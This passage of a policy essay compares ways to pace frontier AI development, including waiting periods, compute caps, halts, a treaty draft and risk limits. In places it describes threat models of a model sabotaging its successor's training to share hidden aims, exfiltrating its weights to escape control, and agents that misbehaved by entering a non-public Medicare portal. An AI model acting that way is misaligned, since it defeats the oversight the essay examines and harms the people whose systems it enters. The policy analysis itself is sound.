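A share cap slows progress whether it is fast or slow, while a wait has almost no effect when progress is slow. If each model in the example cut the time to build the next by only a twentieth, a three-month wait would delay the company by four or five days per generation, compared with six weeks when each model halves the time. The AI Futures Project therefore expects people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming to find the rule acceptable, because they would expect it to hardly matter. They could accept the Institute for Progress's threshold for the same reason, but someone would have to decide that it had been crossed, which a wait doesn't require.

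Limiting which models may do AI research also has better timing than the compute floors, because in the group's modelling it allows faster progress while models are weak and slows progress more once they are strong, when the extra time is worth more.

The group's second argument concerns sabotage. A sufficiently capable model with hidden aims could tamper with its successor's training so that the successor shared those aims. It can't do so while the company keeps it away from that work. A nine-month lag would also give customers and testers time to use the model before it got the chance, and they would probably find some of its faults.

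This depends on a third claimed advantage, that the public gets each model before the company's own researchers may use it for AI research. Companies often use their best models internally first. Reversing the order would let governments and everyone else see what the models can do before they speed up research. But no version of the rule requires a company to release anything. A company would lose a lot of money by holding back a finished model for nine months, so it would probably release it, but it could easily wait 14 days. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, so it could start using a model it finishes now for AI research on day 15, while the public still can't use it.

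A fixed wait also stays the same length whatever the company learns during it. Suppose testers catch a model in its first week trying to make its successor loyal to itself. The company should then withdraw the model until it has fixed the problem, as the AI Futures Project says in its case for regulating risk directly. Under the waiting rule alone, the model could start research after the same wait as a model with a clean record. Amodei's outline deals with this through the government's power to block internal use, which is a good reason to judge his fourth principle together with the second and fifth.

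### Six generations of fourteen days

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the 14 days are close to worthless. He supposes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude will bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, less than three months, before a likely catastrophe.

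Häggström chose assumptions that favour Anthropic. He thinks six generations may well be too many, and fewer generations would mean fewer waits. He also assumes that research makes no progress during the 14 days, and that the company doesn't save up ideas for the new model to work through as soon as its wait ends. Anthropic hasn't promised either of these things. If research continues at half speed, as in the dated example, the total delay falls from 84 days to 42.

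More detailed modelling gives a similar figure. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. They also say the delay is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. His estimate is not independent of theirs, since both use the AI Futures Project's modelling, and he stresses that his estimates are uncertain.

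The longer wait would gain more time by Häggström's arithmetic, since six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 360 to 540 days. That would roughly match the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. But the calculation again assumes that research stops during each wait, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain a year.

Amodei wants every company to wait 60 to 90 days, but won't make Anthropic wait while OpenAI and others are free to carry on. Häggström objects more to that condition than to the length of the wait. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do, and that Anthropic could also abandon the project altogether. Waiting alone is difficult for Amodei because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the dated example, a three-month wait slows a company by six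 weeks per generation, so after two generations a rival that started three months behind would have caught up. Anthropic would be worse off, but whether anyone else would be depends on whether Anthropic's lead makes the world safer.

Amodei believes it does, through what he calls a Race to the Top, in which a leading company adopts good practices and others copy them to compete for staff and customers. The 14-day wait is an obvious one to copy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate", and that the company pushes its rivals to race by racing to stay ahead. He points out that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place. If so, Anthropic could wait longer than 14 days and still have some influence.

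Mowshowitz and Amodei both want federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further on frontier safety. A state could then, in principle, require a wait of more than 90 days.

Amodei called the 14-day wait a "first small step" and an experiment when he announced it, and said Anthropic might lengthen it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), he also argued that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. This is true, and two weeks is long enough to run some tests before a model helps train the next one. But the pledge doesn't require the model to pass any test.

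The better defence of 14 days is that Anthropic will learn how to run a waiting period. It will have to decide which projects count as capability research, keep one model out of them while still using others, and find out how its staff try to get around the rule. A company that can do this for 14 days can do it for 90. Lifland values the experiment partly for this reason, and calls the delay itself "non-negligible". He also supports the 60-to-90-day wait as a good first step, but would make it longer. He thinks the 14-day wait matters more than Anthropic's one-off decision to start its next big training run six weeks late, if Anthropic keeps the wait in place throughout the period of rapid progress.

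### As many old models as the chips allow

No version of the rule limits how many copies of an older model a company may run. A company that has to wait for its new model can use the spare chips to run more copies of the old one, and for some work, more copies can make up for lower quality. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 13% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and by October the figure was 35%. If the March agents had tried each task three times, with an independent 13% chance of success each time, they would have succeeded at least once on 34% of tasks, so triple the compute would have achieved nearly the same result as seven months of progress.

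The real gain from extra copies would be smaller, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again in the same way, and someone has to identify which of the three attempts worked. A set of tests makes that easy for a bug fix, but it is hard for a research plan. So a wait has the most effect on work that depends on judgement, and the least on routine coding and experiments that a company can check automatically. To slow that routine work as well, a regulator would have to limit compute or the number of copies.

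## The case for a full stop

Under a share cap, an AI company can still use some of its chips to build its next model, and under a waiting period it can still use older models to do that work. People who want a stop would allow neither. But they use "stop" to mean three different rules, and under two of them a company could keep building better models.

### Three rules called a stop

A full stop ends a company's internal use of its own AI. OpenAI's researchers would have to write their own code and run their own experiments, while customers kept using the same models. Reinforcement learning would probably end too. But researchers could still train a larger model on human-written text, using human-written software. And unless the ban covered other companies' models, OpenAI's staff could use Anthropic's instead.

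A ban on using AI in capability research is narrower than a full stop. The AI Futures Project mentions it as the extreme form of its limit on which models may do research. AI agents could still look for security holes or help safety researchers, and people could still improve models without AI. Even if AI caused all of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, the ban would only return the company to roughly its historical rate of progress, which was already fast.

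A halt in capability gains covers all work that makes frontier models more capable, whether people or AI agents do it. Existing models keep running; "the AIs themselves aren't paused," as a commenter on *misaligned incentives in pause scenarios* put it.

| Rule | What it ends | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | All internal inference, including coding agents, tests and monitoring | Customer service; research and training by hand |
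| Ban on AI in capability research | AI help with training, experiments and training data | Customer service; AI in safety and security work; capability research by hand |
| Halt in capability gains | All work that makes frontier models more capable | Customer service; existing models in other internal work |

The best arguments for a stop support the halt, and support a ban on internal use only as part of it.

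### Driving in fog

Häggström compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. In the autumn he described Amodei's proposal as slowing to about 50 km/h. After Amodei put numbers on it in November, Häggström said he should have written 85. The car still reaches the edge at any of these speeds, so he wants Anthropic and OpenAI to stop, without waiting for each other. This position is known as Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness (SURA).

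An example with invented numbers shows when he is right. Suppose each new generation of models has a 5% chance of being the one that nobody can control. The chance of disaster over six generations is then about 26%, whether they take one year or three. Slowing down helps only if people use the extra time to make each generation safer. If they cut the risk per generation to 2.5%, the total falls to about 14%.

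The comparison leaves out that a slow car needs less distance to stop, so at walking pace a driver can see the edge in time, even in fog. Slowing down AI would help in the same way only if tests revealed the danger in one model before the company trained a more dangerous one. But nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. The paper therefore proposes stopping well short of the danger. Its draft treaty bans even activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, because nobody knows which advance would produce it.

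Amodei thinks the size of the risk from AI depends on how carefully companies train, inspect and restrain their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts his view more than he argues for it. For illustration, the AI Futures Project supposes a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development continues at full speed, and about 40% with a well-run domestic slowdown that keeps the United States ahead of China. Anyone who believes the risk would still be near 40% after a slowdown has good reason to want more than a slowdown.

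Some dangers also don't shrink with the number of copies. If tests showed that a model would try to escape its developer's control, a limit of 1,000 copies wouldn't help much. A single copy that got hold of the weights could send them to chips outside the company, where the limit doesn't apply. One copy could also hide a fault in the next model's training code. The number of copies matters more for dangers like the July break-in.

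The obvious response to a dangerous model is to withdraw it from everyone, including customers. With only a full stop on internal use, customers could keep using the model, while its developers could no longer run it to find out what was wrong.

### A halt by treaty

The MIRI draft is the most developed plan for a halt and is the Plan S that Larsen and Dean hope might replace a cap. The United States and China would lead a coalition of as many countries as possible. The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run could use.

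| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

MIRI deliberately set these limits below what companies were already doing. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum. Clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at their full rated speed would need two years to reach the maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could reach it quickly in secret with a cluster of that size.

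A limit on training wouldn't hold for long if research continued. As methods improve, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today could be trained within the limit in about two years. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the limits harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no way to avoid it.

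A halt that began now would also need controls on internal use, which Scher and colleagues' draft doesn't contain. They wanted the halt to begin before AI could do much AI research. Once a model can, they wrote, governments have to control inference as well as training, because the model could find methods that make up for the missing hardware. They planned to enforce the research ban partly by interviewing researchers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But AI agents already do a good deal of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic.

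The halt could last for decades. Before lifting it, governments might require that alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years, that experts agree their methods would work on superintelligence, and that strong controls on misuse are in place. A single, globally monitored project would then proceed cautiously. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They admit that a halt would sacrifice useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. Governments could also abuse the powers they need to enforce the halt.

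Supporters of a halt worry that a milder limit won't survive political pressure. A company that finds 15% of its compute too little will ask for 20%, and the AI Futures Project itself would let American companies speed up if China came too close. The MIRI treaty would be harder to weaken because the United States and China could each veto a change. The director of its technical agency could alter the training limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

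But a halt means giving up much more than a cap does, so the pressure to end it would also be greater. A government that gives in to pressure may let capability research rise from 15% to 20% of compute under a cap, whereas under a halt it may let companies go straight back to full speed.

### All compute to customers

The AI Futures Project's simplest option needs only one government. For a limited time, AI companies could use their compute only to serve customers and would have to leave any spare chips idle. This would both stop companies' internal use of AI and ban frontier training. Officials wouldn't have to decide which projects count as capability research, because no research project could use the chips. The group thinks the US government could impose such a rule with almost no preparation.

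In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company without a cap uses about a fifth of its compute to serve customers. Under the 100% rule, it would need nearly five times as much customer demand to keep all its chips busy. The rule would also have to count misuse classifiers as part of serving customers, or the company would have to turn them off.

The group admits that its rule has two gaps. Companies could stockpile training data. If a government announced in March that the halt would start in June, a company could have its models write training examples for three months, then use them as soon as the halt ended. Imposing the halt without notice would prevent most of this. Human engineers could also keep making inference more efficient, testing their improvements while serving customers. If they halved the compute needed to run each copy of a model, the company could run twice as many research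 agents on the day the halt ended. Still, neither gap would let a company train a frontier model during the halt.

It matters that the rule stops research as well as large training runs. Anthropic recently delayed its next big run by six weeks while its research continued. Lifland estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

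In August the AI Futures Project called the 100% rule a stopgap until the government had a system for letting companies train again. If catastrophic capabilities still seemed far away, the group would skip the halt and start with one of its milder options. Lifland now prefers an immediate pause, which he thinks would also show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

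### The risk of resuming from a worse position

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. An international halt would address the first if China kept to it, though Amodei is right that a halt by one company or country would not. A halt would also delay real benefits, and some people would die waiting for a cure, but society would keep the AI that already exists. His case against an international halt then depends on the third reason. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, so he and Häggström disagree less about principle than about how likely companies are to build AI safely.

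Leicht (2026) says in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that halting progress and then resuming it from a worse position would be a blunder. He explained why in a reply to *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a critique of one of his earlier essays. AI companies depend on investors who expect better models, and he doubts that the companies' finances would survive a halt. Some of their chips would go to other uses. But everyone would still know that advanced AI was possible, so governments and others would look for ways to build it without huge data centres. The next attempt might be harder to detect, and it might not start in the United States.

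The critique's reply is that a halt is meant to provide time to improve the situation, and that the present situation isn't good enough to protect because nobody has solved alignment. Both points are fair, but they don't show that Leicht is wrong about the investors. His objection is weaker against a halt of a few months under the 100% rule, because companies would keep all their revenue from customers, and much stronger against a halt of several decades.

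Leicht also expects that politicians would pass a poor version of a halt, in one country, with no limits on how companies use AI internally. One candidate is the moratorium on new data centres proposed by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which would do little to stop companies from using their existing chips for research. Sanders's bill does, however, restrict chip exports to countries without AI safety laws. Leicht thinks that if nobody offers politicians a clever way to slow AI, they will use a blunt one, such as giving all compute to external inference.

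### What a ban on all internal use would cost

To study a model, researchers have to run it, which is internal inference. Under a full stop without exemptions, a company couldn't test a new model before selling it. It could still read the model's weights, but it couldn't give the model a task to see whether it cheats. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong with it. If he is right, researchers could usefully spend years studying them during a halt in capability gains, but a full stop would make that impossible.

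Safety researchers would also lose their AI assistants, which did far better than two people on the one problem tested in Anthropic's April experiment. Scher and colleagues doubt that AI can solve the hard parts of alignment, because early systems may be too weak and stronger ones may not be trustworthy. If so, a ban would set safety research back less than AI companies expect. But it would still take away the agents that run experiments and repair broken jobs, which safety researchers need whether the ideas come from people or AI.

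A company that stopped using AI agents internally would no longer need AI to monitor them. It would still need AI to monitor customers, because people use the models for cyberattacks and other crimes. A rule that counted the classifiers that detect misuse as internal use would remove this protection while leaving the models on sale.

Security teams would be at a similar disadvantage. Attackers could still use AI, as customers or by running models that anyone can download, while the company's defenders searched their own code by hand. The AI Futures Project says that American AI companies are far from being able to keep out a hostile government. It suggests that they work as fast as possible on security while they slow down on capabilities, but a full stop would slow down both.

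A regulator could avoid most of these drawbacks by exempting testing, monitoring, safety research and security work. The rule would then be close to a ban on using AI for capability research, and the regulator would again have to decide which work makes models more capable.

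## The case against rationing compute

People who want a stop think a compute cap does too little. Its other critics say it limits the wrong thing, lets rivals catch up, or does more harm than good.

### Limiting risk instead of compute

A 15% cap puts the same limit on careful and reckless research, and may even favour the reckless kind. Suppose one company builds models whose reasoning people can follow, though this takes more compute for each gain in capability. A competitor builds models that need less compute to train but are much harder to understand. If both are capped at 15%, the careful company makes less progress with its allowance, which gives it a new reason to copy its competitor.

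In August the AI Futures Project described an alternative to rationing compute, a maximum permitted risk. The government would choose several outside assessors, who would have the same access as employees at every frontier company. Each assessor would estimate how likely each company's work in the coming period was to end in an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average the estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company. A company above the limit would have to reduce its risk but could decide how.

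The group's example limit is a 1% risk per month. It chose this figure to keep the total risk near the 40% it supposes for a well-run domestic slowdown. It assumes that three companies working at full speed would need 18 months to get from fully automated coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. If each company runs a 1% risk per month for those 18 months, the total risk is about 42%.

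But the regulation would also slow the companies down. If the 18 months became 30, the same monthly risk would add up to about 60%, and the regulator would have to cut the limit to below 0.6% to bring the total back to 40%. So anyone who sets a monthly limit also has to guess how long it will apply.

Even a 1% risk is high. As the group points out, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. Yet the group thinks companies might struggle to stay under 1%, because they would need plans for events such as a training run that produces a far more capable model than anyone expected.

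Unlike a compute cap, a risk limit lets a company do research faster if it does it more safely. Companies could agree to switch to methods that were ten times less efficient but safer, since this would improve each company's risk score. A company could also spend more on monitoring, or leave a model's written reasoning alone during training so that it remained a fair guide to what the model was doing.

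Rationing compute depends on someone being able to estimate the risk. METR's report on risks at the frontier companies gives no probabilities, even though many of those companies supplied internal information for it. A company with billions at stake would press assessors for a low number, and an assessor who gave in would be hard to catch because there is no right answer to compare the estimate with. The limit would also do little to encourage research whose benefits come years later, since it covers only near-term risk.

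Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against a narrower version, in which a company may not deploy a model until auditors accept its argument that the model is safe. Westover thinks this would fall short even if auditors could always tell whether a model would do direct harm if deployed. Thieves could still steal a dangerous model that its developer had kept switched off, and companies would have a reason to avoid the tests in which models tend to misbehave. In reality auditors can't always tell, and nobody knows even in theory how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Westover expects auditors to approve such models anyway, under pressure to keep progress going, and companies to carry on as before with their approval. The theft argument is weaker against the August plan, whose assessors judge a company's whole operation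 and could count poor security against it.

For now, Westover prefers blunt rules, such as a six-month wait before a new model may do AI research. Another is an absolute cap on compute for capability research, set at 10% of what the company was using at the end of 2026.

In practice a regulator would probably want both kinds of rule. Lifland accepts that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, even though companies will contest every such decision, because it would otherwise have to trust them to weigh the public's interest themselves. According to elifland and romeo, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger prefers to slow progress by blocking the internal use of models, mostly as part of a system of risk assessments. But his approach also needs compute accounts, because a company that had promised to keep a risky model out of its research could break the promise on unmonitored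 chips. For this reason, Lifland thinks nearly every limit short of switching off the chips requires audited records of how companies use them.

### Gates, speed limits and gaming

Leicht divides pacing proposals into three types. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, and a compute cap is the main example. Safety gates hold a company back until it meets some standard, roughly as a risk limit would. Speed limits restrict how much progress a company can make in a given time, whatever it spends. Leicht thinks sustainable pacing would combine all three in sequence.

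He says input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they are also fairly easy to game. Larsen and Dean, who advocate the cap, partly agree. They write that their basic accounting method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have a strong reason to cheat. They think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company allowed to use 15% for capability research might really be using 21%, or 40% more than the rule permits.

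A company could also obey the rule and get more out of its allowance. If its researchers find a method that needs half the compute, they can run twice as many experiments, and a cap gives them a strong reason to look for such methods. A speed limit would address this by measuring the models instead of the chips.

OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed something close to a speed limit, based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Companies would agree not to go below a certain score until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, so the proposal is also partly a safety gate.

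Pachocki himself names four problems. Scores are hard to compare between companies and are a poor guide to what a model can do. They miss any improvement made after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weak. They think the limit would be good, but not as good as other proposals. Companies could still game a limit based on measured progress. They would have less reason to misreport their chips, but more reason to build models that do badly on the test.

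### China's chance to catch up

An American cap would not bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project estimates that they are 4 to 8 months behind and would need about a year to catch up after an American halt, because they would have less to copy. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

An American lead of any size is worth little if China can steal the models. With security as weak as it is now, China might have superhuman AI almost immediately after American companies built it. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks slowing down to work on security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. That depends on companies doing the security work, which a compute cap doesn't require.

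*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, is more optimistic. Parrack thinks the United States' lead of a few months in research matters less than its lead of several years in compute. The country has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the American company's advantage makes its research roughly 1.9 times as fast when both companies have equally good AI. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in compute because researchers can't split every problem into pieces and work on them all at once.

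Parrack's two figures imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, so we can estimate how much a 15% cap would slow research. The table assumes that the Chinese company uses half its compute for capability research. The 64% comes from Larsen and Dean's imaginary company without a cap.

| | Total compute | Share for capability research | Compute for capability research | Research speed |
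|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 1 |
| American company, no cap | 3.5 | 64% | 2.24 | 2.1 |
| American company, 15% cap | 3.5 | 15% | 0.53 | 1.0 |

Under the cap, the American company would go from about twice the speed of its Chinese rival to about the same speed, so it would keep its lead but stop extending it. If the Chinese company also spent 64% on research, the American one would be about a tenth slower and would lose roughly a month of its lead each year. It would lose more if Chinese companies kept copying American work, which the table doesn't account for.

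Parrack also argues that even if China caught up in research, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including several defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If each spent half a unit on research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other work and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American companies each did that much research separately, the ratio would still be 15 to 1. Theft wouldn't change it much either, since a stolen model still needs chips to run on.

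Parrack discusses three weak points in the case. One is that China could pool its chips in a single national project while American companies kept working separately. If four equal companies shared all of America's compute, each would have 2.25 times as much as the whole of China. Under a 15% cap, each could use the equivalent of 34% of China's compute for research, while the Chinese project would use 50%. The cap would have to be about 22% for each American company to match the Chinese project.

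The advantage could also shrink if export controls failed while the United States was slowing down, because China would then have both the chips and the methods. Finally, the United States could slow down too much by mistake and let China pull ahead. A large stock of chips might not be enough to catch a rival whose AI was already better at research.

Of these, the export controls are the easiest for Congress to act on. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills to restrain China's progress, arguing that there are ways to hold back a rival besides racing it. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Leicht thinks politicians no longer see competition with China as a sufficient reason to leave American AI companies alone, and that both Congress and the executive branch could soon be willing to slow them down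 with or without a deal.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

American companies also worry about each other. Anthropic recently tried slowing down alone, on a small scale. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei, the company's CEO, said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

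It is much less substantial as a way of slowing progress, if Lifland is right that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Some readers wondered whether it was a delay at all. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and was spending the compute on later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Others replied that Amodei had been so public about the pause that an employee would probably expose a fake, and that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. An audited account of Anthropic's compute for October and December would settle the question better than either argument.

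Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, to $98.85, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before. That is weak evidence that investors would tolerate a real slowdown. Amodei published his plan for legislation in the same essay as the 14-day waiting period, so investors may have been reacting to either, and a delay that barely slows research shouldn't cost shareholders much. Anthropic also faced unusually weak competition, because OpenAI, by Parrack's account, had lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

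The commenter Roger Dearnaley explained why Anthropic wouldn't go much further alone. In his example, AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic gets there first and 60% if anyone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, staying in the race raises the overall odds to 70%, while quitting would leave them at 60%. This argument is weaker if Anthropic's presence makes everyone else hurry, as Mowshowitz complains. If the extra haste lowered the two chances to 70% and 50%, the overall odds would be 60% whether Anthropic raced or quit.

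None of this counts against a cap that the law imposes on every American company at once. The fear of domestic rivals is a good argument for such a cap, since a company that slows down under a common rule doesn't fall behind the others. The AI Futures Project also sees a voluntary route, in which companies trust a shared set of risk assessments and slow down in small steps, each watching whether the others do the same. It admits that this route is very fragile, because a single company that stopped cooperating could cause all of them to start racing again.

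### What a slower year would cost

The most serious drawback of a cap is that it would delay the benefits of AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a cap delays such cures by a year, people will die whom the cures would have saved.

We can put a rough upper limit on the harm from delay. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI prevented all of those deaths from the day it arrived, which is very optimistic, a year's delay would lose 60 million lives. A takeover that killed everyone would kill about eight billion people. The delay would therefore save lives on balance if it cut the chance of such a takeover by more than 0.75 percentage points, for example from 20% to 19%. Counting future generations would lower this threshold, while counting how much better AI could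 make people's lives would raise it. For anyone who thinks the risk is near 20%, the harder question is whether people would use the year well enough to reduce it at all.

KatjaGrace (2026) makes the same point without the arithmetic in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She thinks the stakes of overregulating AI are minuscule compared with those of underregulating it, and that most badly designed rules would at worst slow things down by accident.

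A delay is harder to justify if it could become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends only on cheaper chips and growing investment, and that the investment can vanish because investors scare easily. On this view, a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long period with little money for AI, and never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction now. KatjaGrace finds this fear strange, since people are unlikely to forget about the technology forever if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

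Both are arguing about a pause. A share cap should worry investors less, because companies would still sell AI and still improve it, though more slowly. By the square-root rule, a company that cut capability research from 64% of its compute to 15% would do that research at about half speed. The policy writer Dean Ball wants something milder. In a comment quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he says that he and most of the people he knows who signed the July letter want a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". On that view, the public would give up only part of a future acceleration.

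A cap might not slow companies down. Rao (2026) sums up the idea in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." Parrack compares it to a runner pacing herself over a long race, and points to the setbacks haste has caused OpenAI. The company has lost time to pauses and has had to notify more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved on their systems. The agents got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia, among other places. If a steadier pace avoided such setbacks, companies could recover some of the time lost to a cap. But a compute cap doesn't make anyone more careful. A company with less compute for research might be tempted to cut back on the checks that prevent these accidents, unless the rule exempted safety work, as Larsen and Dean's does.

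In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a different reason to doubt that the speed of research matters so much. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They would put more effort into reforming institutions and making society resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

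If they are right, the public would lose less from a cap than Amodei's hopes suggest, because hospitals and drug regulators would need years to absorb the AI that already exists. The cap would also achieve less, because the same slowness would limit the damage from new models. Leicht draws the opposite lesson from slow institutions, because passing a law can take longer than building a new generation of models, and people who defend computer networks may still be dealing with one powerful model when a freely available equivalent appears. Slow adoption also offers the least protection in an AI company's own research. OpenAI's researchers quadrupled their typical spending on agents in about two months, without waiting for outside institutions to adapt. Kapoor and his co-authors take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence.

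The best-known sceptics in industry and government mostly dispute ideas related to a cap rather than the cap itself. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, doubts the talk of recursive self-improvement. But according to Leicht, he wants companies to spend more compute on good products and less on a process that might become uncontrollable, which is roughly what a share cap would require. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might make the same shift voluntarily, though Leicht adds that a cynic would expect this from a company better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs.

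According to Parekh, Jensen Huang, who heads the chip-maker Nvidia, has disagreed with Amodei all year about China and open-source AI. That dispute also matters for a cap, because Amodei wants to keep restricting chip exports and Parrack's nine-to-one advantage depends on those restrictions.

Leicht thinks people who want AI to advance quickly have their own reason to support some kind of pacing. In his view, their greatest fear should be a government taking control of who may build and use AI, which he considers most likely if progress becomes fast enough to frighten politicians.

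## Limiting copies or tasks instead of compute

Many objections to a compute cap arise because chips are only an input. Two companies with the same number of chip-hours can run very different numbers of agents and give them very different work. A regulator could limit both directly, by capping the number of copies of a model that run at once or by deciding which tasks AI may do.

### Turning chips into copies

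A cap on copies would have to define a copy as an agent rather than as a loaded set of model weights. One loaded set can serve dozens of agents at the same time, adding a token to each agent's text at every step, and each agent works on its own task.

The number of copies a company can run depends on how fast each one runs. A hypothetical company has 10,000 chips for internal inference, and each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, for a total of 20 million. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, the company can run 400,000 copies, or 40 per chip. Its engineers then write software that doubles the output of every chip.

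| | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new software | 400,000 | 50 | 20 million |
| After, with a cap of 10,000 chips | 800,000 | 50 | 40 million |
| After, with a cap of 400,000 copies | 400,000 | 100 | 40 million |

Neither cap stops the company from doubling its output. The copy cap is looser, because the company could buy another 10,000 chips and run its 400,000 copies even faster. It might prefer faster copies to more copies, since some problems can't be split into parts for many agents to work on at once.

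A company that runs fewer copies of a model can run each one faster, but its total output still falls. At each step a chip reads the model's weights from memory once for all the copies it is running, so a chip with fewer copies produces less in total. Suppose a chip running 40 copies generates 50 tokens a second for each, and cutting the number to 20 raises the speed of each to 80. The chip's output falls from 2,000 tokens a second to 1,600, so a cap that halved the number of copies would reduce the company's output by only a fifth.

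A cap that counts every copy equally would also push companies towards their most powerful models, because a small model would use up as much of the limit as a large one. A waiting period is meant to do the opposite. The regulator could give more weight to copies of larger and faster models, but the weighted total would be a rough measure of compute, which is easier to measure directly.

Companies would have other ways around the limit. An agent's unfinished work is mostly text and files, so a company could save it while the agent waits for an experiment, run a different agent, and reload the first one later. This way, it could keep a million projects going with 400,000 copies running at any moment. It could also rent agents from a competitor. Lifland notes that waiting periods have the same problem, because auditors can't enforce them unless they know that a company isn't using other companies'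 public models for its research. Counting attempts made during reinforcement learning would limit training, but exempting them would encourage companies to relabel other work as reinforcement learning. A cap on internal inference has the same problem.

### Agents have a small share of research compute

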